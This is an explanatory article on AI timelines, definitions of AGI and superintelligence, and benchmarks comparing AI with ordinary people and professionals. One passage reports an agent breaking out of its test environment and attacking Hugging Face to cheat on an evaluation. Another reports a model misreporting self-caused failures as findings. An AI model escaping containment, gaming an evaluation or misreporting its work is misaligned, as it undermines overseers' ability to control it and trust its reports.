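# Could AI assistants surpass the median human and lead to superintelligence within a decade?

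## What is being claimed, and by whom?

Since the early 2020s, the heads of the largest artificial intelligence companies have predicted that AI assistants will soon match the general ability of an ordinary person, if they do not already. They also say that superintelligence, meaning systems far beyond the best human experts, could follow within about ten years, and that the result will be good for humanity only if companies and governments do certain things along the way. Most of the well-known wording comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the assistant ChatGPT. Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have made their own predictions, with different dates and often with different meanings for the same words.

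### The basic terms

A language model is a computer program that predicts text by giving a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To generate text, software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this produces sentences, computer code or proofs. The model's behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers, which are set by training. A training program runs the model over enormous quantities of text, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and shifts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. Developers then train the model further on examples and rewards, so that it follows instructions and solves problems instead of just continuing a text.

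Training models, running them and trying out new methods all use compute, the industry's word for computing power. Developers judge the results with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A more basic measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −ln p over a long text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the true next token a chance of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor has a lower one. Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that OpenAI treats perplexity as its "closest approximation of model IQ".

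An AI assistant is a language-model system that people instruct in ordinary language, such as ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. People call it an agent when it carries out many steps on its own, such as reading a company's code, changing it, running the tests and fixing what fails. In January 2025, TIME still had to explain to its readers that agents were systems that might act for days at a time, and it quoted Altman's guess that the first of them might "join the workforce" that year.

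Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, though this definition doesn't specify which humans. TIME quoted OpenAI's traditional definition as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". It also described a contractual definition, reportedly agreed between OpenAI and its backer Microsoft, under which AGI arrives when a system can generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, at that time $100 billion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book popularised the idea of superintelligence, defines it as a mind that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Several of the dated predictions below concern AI that would not meet this demanding definition.

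### Three claims and two sorts of condition

A person could accept one of the predictions and reject the others. The claim that assistants pass the median human (the person in the middle of the population on a given ability) is about measurement, and in principle someone can check it today. The claim that superintelligence follows within ten years is a forecast, and passing the median does not guarantee it, because AI could settle a little above the middle of the human range. People usually connect the two with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The claim that the outcome will be good only under certain conditions is partly about technology and partly about politics.

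The conditions are of two kinds, which public discussion often mixes. Some belong to the forecast. Altman (2024), in *The Intelligence Age*, based his timetable on deep learning, the family of methods behind today's language models, which had improved predictably as people put more resources into it. The date would slip if money, chips or electricity ran short, or if the current approach stopped improving. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, regards that last worry as settled. He said of the old debate about how far text models can go that "it is going to go to AGI" (Big Technology, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, April 2026). Researchers' forecasts are conditional in a similar way. TIME reported that the largest survey of AI researchers asked them to assume that science continues without interruption.

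Altman also set conditions for a good outcome. In the same 2024 essay, he argued that AI could bring shared prosperity if people make compute cheap and spread the benefits widely. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked for systems that are safe, under human control and aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. They also wanted the resulting power spread widely. At a summit in India in February 2026, Altman said that no company and no system "can deliver a good future on its own", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*.

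If the world took these conditions seriously, superintelligence might arrive years later than predicted, or never. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI included a possible cap on annual growth in frontier capability among its governance demands. In its 2026 principles, OpenAI foresees periods when it will have to work with governments to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Constantin reported that Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November 2026 that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. A date from Altman could therefore be a forecast of what happens if nobody slows down, or of what happens if everyone meets the conditions. The dated statements below don't make clear which he means.

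### The median co-worker

The phrase "median human" is Altman's own. It drew wide attention in September 2023, after a magazine profile used it; Oxford Internet Institute's *Tech bros like OpenAI’s Sam Altman keep obsessing* (2023) is dated 28 September. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI* traces the phrase to a 2022 interview, and Miessler (2023), in *OpenAI’s Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*, noted on 22 January 2023 that Altman had already defined AGI this way several times. The phrase therefore predates the profile and probably dates from 2022.

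The definition of AGI matters more than the date. Altman described AGI as "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a coworker". IBTimes UK also gives a longer version, in which AGI could do "anything that you'd be happy with a remote coworker doing" from behind a computer, including learning to be a doctor or a very competent programmer.

Altman's standard is harder to meet than the word "median" suggests. The median person is not a doctor and has not learned to program well. Miessler, a technology writer, pointed out that the median IQ is 100 by construction, and guessed that a solid programmer, lawyer or scientist needs something closer to 120. He concluded that Altman meant a competent professional whom an employer could train to do anything. Read literally, the standard requires an assistant to beat half the population at a task, whereas the co-worker reading requires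 one that an employer could put into any desk job, teach the work and rely on. An assistant might meet the literal standard on every examination and still fail as a co-worker in an ordinary office. Neither reading covers physical work, since Altman's co-worker works only at a computer.

In 2023, Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, called the comparison of AI with median or average humans "a bit offensive". It may be, but that doesn't affect whether the comparison is useful, which most critics that year did not dispute.

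### Altman's dates

OpenAI published its ten-year statement on 22 May 2023 under the names of Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder. They wrote that it was "conceivable that within the next ten years", or by May 2033, AI systems would outdo experts in most domains and match the output of one of the largest corporations of the day. "Conceivable" commits them to little more than being unable to rule this out. Their threshold is also much lower than Bostrom's, which is greatly exceeding everyone in virtually all domains, although the post describes superintelligence as "dramatically more capable than even AGI".

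Sixteen months later Altman used the word itself, writing on 23 September 2024, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)." *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (Morris, 2024) helped to spread the statement. If "a few thousand" means 2,000 to 4,000, the window runs from March 2030 to September 2035, and 3,000 days end in December 2032. Altman was more confident that superintelligence would arrive than he was about the timing, which he called only "possible". Fox Business' *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think* gives the rest of the sentence, in which he allows that it may take longer but says he is confident "we'll get there", a claim that no date could refute because it sets no deadline.

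Altman's claims grew stronger during 2025. In January he said that AGI would "probably get developed" during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029. In June, he wrote in his blog post *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, as AI News reported. He also wrote that ChatGPT is "in some big sense" already more powerful than any human who has ever lived, because hundreds of millions of people rely on it every day, as quoted by The Washington Times (2025). That kind of power is reach, which has no bearing on whether ChatGPT can out-think anyone. The Washington Times also noted that Altman has a large financial incentive to raise expectations.

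The 2030 date comes from an interview with the German newspaper *Die Welt* in September 2025, in which Altman said he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no extraordinarily capable models "that do things that we ourselves cannot do". *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) repeated the words the following June, which can make the forecast look nine months newer than it is. Altman was much more confident here than in 2023 or 2024, but he claimed less, because plenty of software already does things that people cannot. He was more specific when he said that AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries beyond unaided humans within "another couple of years", which he thought would "start to feel like" superintelligence. By that standard, the date is nearer 2027 than 2030.

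In 2026 the predicted dates moved even closer. At the February summit Altman said he expected early forms of superintelligence within a couple of years, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. He added that "sometimes our best guesses are wrong". In August, in interviews for Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), he said OpenAI had not quite reached AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) repeated that deadline and started a countdown to it. In September, in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he promised "much, much, much more capable models coming soon", without saying what they would be able to do.

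Between those statements, in July, Altman also said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The singularity is the point after which technological change becomes unpredictable. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who helped to popularise the term in 2005, expected human-level AI around 2029 and the singularity around 2045. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, asked Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, a research firm, about Altman's remark. The week before, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Jackson agreed that the models had crossed a boundary, but said they had been pursuing a task that people gave them and OpenAI could still shut them down. He thought a singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and can sustain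 itself. Altman has in mind a slower process that begins while daily life still looks normal, but almost any new capability can serve as evidence for that version.

### Musk, Amodei and Hassabis

Musk has given the shortest deadlines. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that he believed AI would surpass the smartest human "by next year", meaning 2026. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence" in about five years, or around 2031 (Ingham, 2026). The later forecast sets a far higher bar, so it is not by itself a retraction of the earlier one. Musk thinks abundance is the most likely result and puts the risk at "not zero".

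Amodei avoids the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" instead. In January 2025 he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he suspected that it would come in "much less than 5 years" and would be technically able to do most or all jobs. He added that this ability might take another one to five years to spread through white-collar work. This distinction between what a system can do and what employers use it for is useful and rare among these predictions.

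Hassabis has been the most cautious of the four. In 2025 he expected AGI, meaning human-level AI, to start to emerge between 2030 and 2035, roughly when Altman's "few thousand days" would put superintelligence. More recently, Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* described Hassabis as thinking that the world is on the verge of AGI and that society is not ready for it.

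| Made | By | Threshold | Strength of the wording | Falls due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | Exceeds expert skill in most domains | "conceivable" | May 2033 |
| September 2024 | Altman | Superintelligence | "possible" | March 2030 to September 2035 |
| January 2025 | Altman | AGI | "probably" | January 2029 |
| 2025 | Hassabis | AGI starts to emerge | A range of years | 2030 to 2035 |
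| September 2025 | Altman | Does things people cannot do | "very surprised" otherwise | 2030 |
| September 2025 | Musk | Smarter than the smartest human | Reported without a hedge | End of 2026 |
| 2026 | Amodei | Able to do most or all jobs | "I suspect" | Well before 2031 |
| February 2026 | Altman | More intellectual capacity inside data centres than outside | "could" | End of 2028 |
| July 2026 | Musk | Exceeds the sum of human intelligence | "may" | About 2031 |
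| August 2026 | Altman | An internal system he would call AGI | No hedge on the date | End of 2026 |

### From the median worker to the best person with AI help

The thresholds in that table measure different things, and the one that Altman and OpenAI emphasise has risen over four years. In 2022 it was a median co-worker. In late 2025, apparently in December, Altman told the Big Technology Podcast that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and proposed that everyone move on to superintelligence. He suggested defining it as a system that could do a better job as President of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory "than any person can even with the assistance of AI". OpenAI included a similar test in a policy paper in April 2026. As *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI* (Tiwari, 2026) summarises it, superintelligence outperforms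 the smartest humans even when AI assists them.

Some of this is attention moving from one milestone to the next. AGI and superintelligence were always different levels, and it is fair to discuss the higher one once the lower one seems close. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, as another milestone that "went whooshing by" while daily life continued. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI*, Altman said that "a lot of people" would have taken systems like GPT-4 for AGI ten years earlier, and that he thought it "great that the goalposts keep getting moved".

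Claims about when the lower milestone, AGI, is reached have also shifted. On the podcast Altman said "okay, fine, we built AGIs". In a 2026 Forbes profile he said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", then explained a few days later that he meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that many medium-sized breakthroughs were still needed. techyes.pages.dev's *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reports both remarks. By August AGI was again said to be a few months away. These statements are hard to reconcile if AGI names a definite level of ability. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that OpenAI had already partly conceded this problem in October 2025, when it set a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 and preferred defining that to trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

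Altman's test for superintelligence compares an AI system with a person who has AI assistance. Suppose the head of a laboratory has the system being tested as an adviser. She can match its performance, apart from the time she takes, by always following its recommendations. The system can do better without her only if she makes things worse, by overruling good advice or by being slow. So AI passes the test only when human judgment stops adding anything at the top of an institution, which is much later than when AI beats the best unaided person. The standard also rises as AI improves, because the assistance improves too. The test would also be very hard to score, because a country has one president at a time, results take years to show, and no one can rerun the term with a different president. Even if AI overtook every unaided expert in every field, observers could still have no agreed way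 to tell whether it was superintelligent by Altman's definition.

Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November 2026 has the same difficulty. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and to loosen them as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They did not say what the first limit should be.

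## Have AI assistants passed the median human?

AI assistants have passed the median adult on most written tests with clear right answers, in many cases years ago. They have not yet shown that they can be the remote co-worker Altman described, who learns whatever the job needs. People who argue about whether AI has passed "the median human" often agree on what the systems can do. They disagree about which humans they mean, which tasks count and how reliable the work has to be.

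### What "median human" can mean

A system's percentile depends on the group it is compared with. Among all adults, the median score on many professional tasks is close to zero. The median adult can't draft a merger contract or read a chest X-ray, so a system that does either badly has passed the median adult but may still be worse than nearly every lawyer or radiologist.

Researchers therefore tend to pick a narrower group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with people, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real-world work draws on knowledge that people mostly get from schooling. Other scales set a higher standard by using "well-educated" or "skilled" adults. About 37% of Americans aged 25 and over had a bachelor's degree or more in 2022, according to *Have We Reached AGI?*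 (2024), so anyone who takes "well-educated adult" to mean a graduate is picturing someone with more education than the median American in that age group.

The answer also depends on how results across tasks are combined. A system at the 90th percentile on eight tasks and the 5th on two has an average percentile of (8 × 90 + 2 × 5) / 10 = 73, well above the median. But it doesn't meet the standard "at or above the median on every task", because it is far below the median on two.

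Very few people meet that standard either. If the ten abilities were independent, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Real abilities are correlated, so such people are more common than that, but someone who is at the median overall will normally be below it on several tasks. An average of 73 is also rare. If the abilities were independent, fewer than one person in a hundred would average that much, because most people's strengths and weaknesses cancel out. So the imaginary system could be better than almost everyone overall and still be useless in a job that needs one of its two weak abilities every day.

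Results also depend on access to tools. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, answer format and access to outside tools. That is a fair way to compare ability, but someone deciding whether to use an agent for office work would rather know how it performs with a browser and a code editor, since the human worker has both.

Small differences in reliability add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of finishing a twenty-step job without error, while a person who gets each step right 99% of the time has about an 82% chance. A gap of four percentage points per step, which would look small on a benchmark, becomes a gap of 46 points on the whole job. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody catches them. Agents that test and repair their own work do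 better than the formula predicts, as do careful people. Benchmarks made of short, separate questions can't show how well either would do on a long job, which is one reason researchers also measure a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time.

### Two formal scales

The scale closest to Altman's phrase is "Levels of AGI", which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it performs. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) restates the thresholds as at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults for a Competent system, the 90th for Expert and the 99th for Virtuoso. The scale also has a level below Competent, called Emerging, for systems about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and a level above Virtuoso,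 called Superhuman, for systems that outperform everyone.

A system can be high on this scale for one task and low for tasks in general. The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo are each Virtuoso at a single game. The language models of 2023 were Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but Competent AGI was "not yet achieved". Competent AGI is roughly equivalent to Altman's median co-worker, with the median taken over skilled adults. Morris and colleagues supplied no fixed set of tests, so two people applying the scale to the same model in 2026 can disagree about its level.

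Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to remove that freedom. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they divide this into abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence. Psychologists built that theory over a century by giving people many tests and finding statistically which scores rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from it, made each worth 10% of a total score on which 100% means AGI, and adapted tests designed for people to measure each ability in a model.

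| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

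GPT-5's 57% means that it collected 57 of the 100 points that a well-educated adult is supposed to have, not that it beats 57% of people. It got full marks in only two of the ten abilities. The total also gives no credit for going beyond human level. A model that could prove new theorems would get the same ten points for mathematics as one that had only mastered algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues say that current systems are far smarter than educated people on some specific tasks. The scores are from October 2025, and GPT-5 is now several generations old, so 57% can't be taken as an estimate for the best models of December 2026.

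Adding scores with equal weights lets strengths make up for weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescored the same two models with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. In general knowledge, GPT-4 scored 100 in four subjects and 0 in culture. Its ordinary average was 80, but its geometric mean was 6.3, and would have been zero if the calculation had not replaced the 0 with a tiny positive number. GPT-5 scored 50 in culture, which raised its geometric mean to 87.1, close to its ordinary average of 90.

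The choice between an ordinary average and a geometric mean is a mathematical form of the old disagreement over whether an assistant must match the median human "on average" or "on every task". A strict geometric mean of GPT-5's ten abilities is zero, because the model scores zero on long-term memory storage. The ordinary average is a reasonable guide to how useful the assistant is if a human colleague can cover the missing ability. If the assistant has to do the whole job alone, the geometric mean is a better guide, because one missing ability can make it fail.

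### Comparisons with ordinary people

The best-known early comparison was misleading because it ranked GPT-4 against an unrepresentative group of test-takers. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), traced the figure to February sittings of the exam, when many candidates are repeating it after failing in July. He put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile among July candidates and at about the 62nd among people taking the exam for the first time. Among those who passed, it was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. All of these people had studied law, and GPT-4 was already far above the median for adults in general on this exam in 2023.

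A creativity test from the same year had a similar result with a more ordinary group of people. Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots for creative uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' ideas got higher ratings on average, partly because many people also wrote down poor ideas, but the best human ideas were as good as the chatbots' or better. The task measures only a small part of creativity, but the typical participant did worse on it than the chatbots.

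A much harder test for language models was to learn something no text could have prepared them for. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and then reach the goal. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize, the foundation behind the games, tested 458 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. They varied in occupation, age and education, and each person could attempt a game only once.

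ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two participants beat each game, not that the median person can. In the published records for 25 of the games, participants finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and more than half of the players finished in only six of the 25. ARC Prize's baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level, which is a higher bar than the median of everyone who played.

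In early 2026 the best models were far below human level on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The models often identified what an action did but failed to infer a general rule, or confused the game with another from their training data. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the second set-up it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

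The two set-ups differ in the harness, the software around a model that passes it the state of the game and stores what it needs between turns. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories. Constantin (2026) objects to the higher score in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. This is a good reason not to rank models by that score, since other companies' models may not have had equivalent help. The objection is weaker when the comparison is with people, who also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the harness that preserves reasoning is arguably fairer for that purpose. Since most of the recorded human attempts ended before the last level, even 62.7% is probably better than the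 median participant's score.

Astra's 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, which is more than $170 per game, since there were at most 110 games outside the public set. ARC Prize paid its participants about $13 per game they attempted. ARC Prize also declined to call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world.

### Comparisons with professionals

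Employers care less about whether an AI beats the median adult than about whether it beats the person who would otherwise do the work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, is built around that comparison. It has 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. The tasks come from professionals with an average of 14 years of experience and require work such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, an expert in the occupation sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a person and one by a model, and ranks them.

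In updated results, the top model won or tied about 74% of these comparisons, and the human professional won the other 26% or so. The 74% includes ties, but the model still won more often than the professional unless nearly half of all the comparisons were ties. The professionals are more experienced than a typical worker, so a model that equals them has probably passed the median skilled worker on this kind of task.

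But the benchmark covers only a narrow kind of task. Someone has already worked out what is needed, gathered the files and written the instructions. The requirements don't change partway through, and graders judge one finished piece of work. Results also depend on how long a model works, so a more capable model can produce worse work if it stops early. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester that runs an adapted version of the benchmark, found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which means it would win about 44% of head-to-head comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for two of Anthropic's models.

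Grading against fixed criteria is harsher than grading against another person's work, because work can be mostly right, and better than the other person's, but still fail some criteria. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over professional documents, Artificial Analysis found that Astra satisfied every criterion in only 31% of attempts, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As in the twenty-step job, the probabilities multiply. If a document has to meet twenty independent criteria and the model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all of them about a third of the time.

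AI agents used to do far worse on whole projects. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a test in which Scale AI, a data company, and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety gave agents real freelance projects in areas like product design, game development and data analysis. A panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. That was in October 2025, before any of today's leading models, so the result is useful mainly for showing how far apart exam scores and performance on paid work were a year ago.

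### Theorems and office work

The most impressive results of 2026 have little to do with the median human, who would score zero. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 50 unpublished problems from current research in theoretical physics. Without AI, a world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties would take much longer. GPT-6 Astra, which had web access and could run its own programs, got 49 final answers right at an average cost of about $2.30 per problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 46, and the best model with downloadable weights got 27.

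One problem is to calculate the Page time, a turning point in how information leaves a black hole, for a particular object in a four-dimensional spacetime. An agent has to recognise the set-up from a very short description, find a paper on the five-dimensional version, adapt the equations and solve them numerically, taking care near points where ordinary methods fail. An author of the original paper needed about a day. Two of the weaker agents found the right paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. With web search switched off, Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems, which suggests that it has memorised much of the physics literature.

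Chandra and colleagues at first thought Astra had got several more problems wrong, but when they checked with the physicists who had supplied the problems, the errors turned out to be in the human solutions. That left one problem Astra had failed, which no agent solved. It required working backwards from a curve to the equation that produced it. These results have some limits, because each agent had one run, some contributors had used AI to work out their own answers, and most of the problems extend a known result by known methods. Even so, no single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the collection, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that the best agents match world experts at such calculations.

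In mathematics, AI systems have done more than extend known results. Chandra and colleagues list several open problems that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. An OpenAI model proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Agents also proved the "dying percolation conjecture", which concerns grids whose links are each open or closed at random. When the share of open links rises above a certain threshold, an infinite connected network appears, and the conjecture was that no such network exists exactly at the threshold. The proof covers grids of two or more dimensions and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Some of the people who prompted agents to new results had no formal mathematical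 training.

Not all of these achievements came from assistants that the public can use. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that the Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal OpenAI model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and that a single system may not have all the abilities that several systems have shown between them. OpenAI then used Astra to formalize and verify the proof. Still, by any reasonable measure, the best systems now rank among or above the best humans at mathematics.

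Surprisingly, no model can yet do ordinary work at Epoch AI to the standard it expects of its staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results with the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work. The leaders in October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have sent every piece back for revision if a person had submitted it.

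When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models, it gave them a token budget so small that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style to work from but still produced a chart too crowded to read, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one. The score leaves out one success, because Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test after finding that Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

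The results changed within a month. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in an agent that is supposed to check its own work.

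This comparison is with specialists hired by a research organisation, so it doesn't show that the models are below the median adult, who would presumably also fail at planning research for Epoch. But it is relevant to the co-worker reading, because employers hire specialists and expect work they don't have to redo.

How precisely someone can state a task and check the answer explains the successes and failures better than difficulty does, since solving the Navier–Stokes problem is much harder than drawing a readable chart. Hong and colleagues found the models stronger on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and weaker where the task needed judgment or a feel for what the examples had in common. Chandra and colleagues make a similar point about physics, where a concrete calculation with a definite answer only appears late in the process. Before that, someone has to choose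 a question worth asking, and perhaps swap it for an easier and equally interesting one if it proves too hard. In their experience, agents are poor at changing direction this way, and when asked for new problems they get absorbed in details that a physicist would find dull. They add that other researchers may have had different experiences, and that none of this is a prediction.

### Learning on the job and physical work

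The co-worker Altman describes could learn to be a doctor. An assistant that retained nothing from one day to the next would be a strange colleague, however clever, and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. Their tests of this ability include remembering the gist of a story after a delay, following a person's preferences and corrections without a reminder, and carrying out a procedure learned earlier.

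The cause is how developers build and sell the systems. Training sets a model's internal numbers, which then usually stay fixed while customers use it. The assistant keeps what it learns at work only as text, either in the conversation or in notes that the software saves and feeds back later. Such text can help a lot. Astra learned unfamiliar games with fewer actions than the median successful player by writing itself compact descriptions of the rules in a shorthand it invented. But its best score was 62.7% when it had only those notes and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning, so a large part of its success depended on how it carried experience forward over a single game. A job requires doing this over months, with far more to remember and no clear signal about which details will matter. None of the tests described here lasts that long, so this part of the co-worker standard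 still has the least evidence either way.

The question is easier to settle for physical work. If "general ability" includes cooking, cleaning, nursing and plumbing, AI assistants have not passed the median human, but most of these comparisons leave such work out. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs. Older proposals included physical tasks. AGI Society's list of suggested tests includes the Wozniak Coffee Test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. An AI assistant can explain how to do this, but it needs a robot to try, so the result also depends on the robot. The same list includes studies that compare the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars with those of human drivers. Most adults can drive, so this is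 a proper comparison with ordinary people, but the software that drives the cars is a specialised system that can't do unrelated work such as accounting.

### Which medians have they passed?

Taken one reading at a time, the evidence supports quite definite answers.

| Reading of "median human" | Passed by December 2026? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All adults, on average over written and computer-based tasks | Yes | Far ahead in knowledge, mathematics and coding; ahead of successful players at unfamiliar games |
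| All adults, on every mental task | Not shown | GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories, and newer models lack a comparable score |
| Skilled workers, on single tasks with full instructions | Yes, for many occupations | Blind graders preferred the professional's work in about a quarter of comparisons |
| Skilled workers, on open-ended work to an employer's standard | No | All six models fell short on every task at Epoch AI |
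| Workers who learn a post over months | Not shown | Tests cover hours, not months |
| All adults, with physical work included | No | Assistants need robots, and most tests leave physical work out |

People making public statements about AGI rarely specify which row they mean. AGI Society quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived", and Brockman of OpenAI as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a writer on AI, defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He explicitly excluded physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. By this definition, he judged Fable 5.2 "almost" there. He thought it still fell well behind people in important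 parts of many tasks, but that the gaps were harder to describe because they no longer came from simple errors.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed a test that is a sensible compromise between "on average" and "on every task". They picked ten very different tasks and agreed that a system that could do at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The imaginary system from earlier, at the 90th percentile on eight tasks and the 5th on two, might pass, though most employers would still want to know which two it failed.

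## How fast are AI systems improving, and where do the trends lead?

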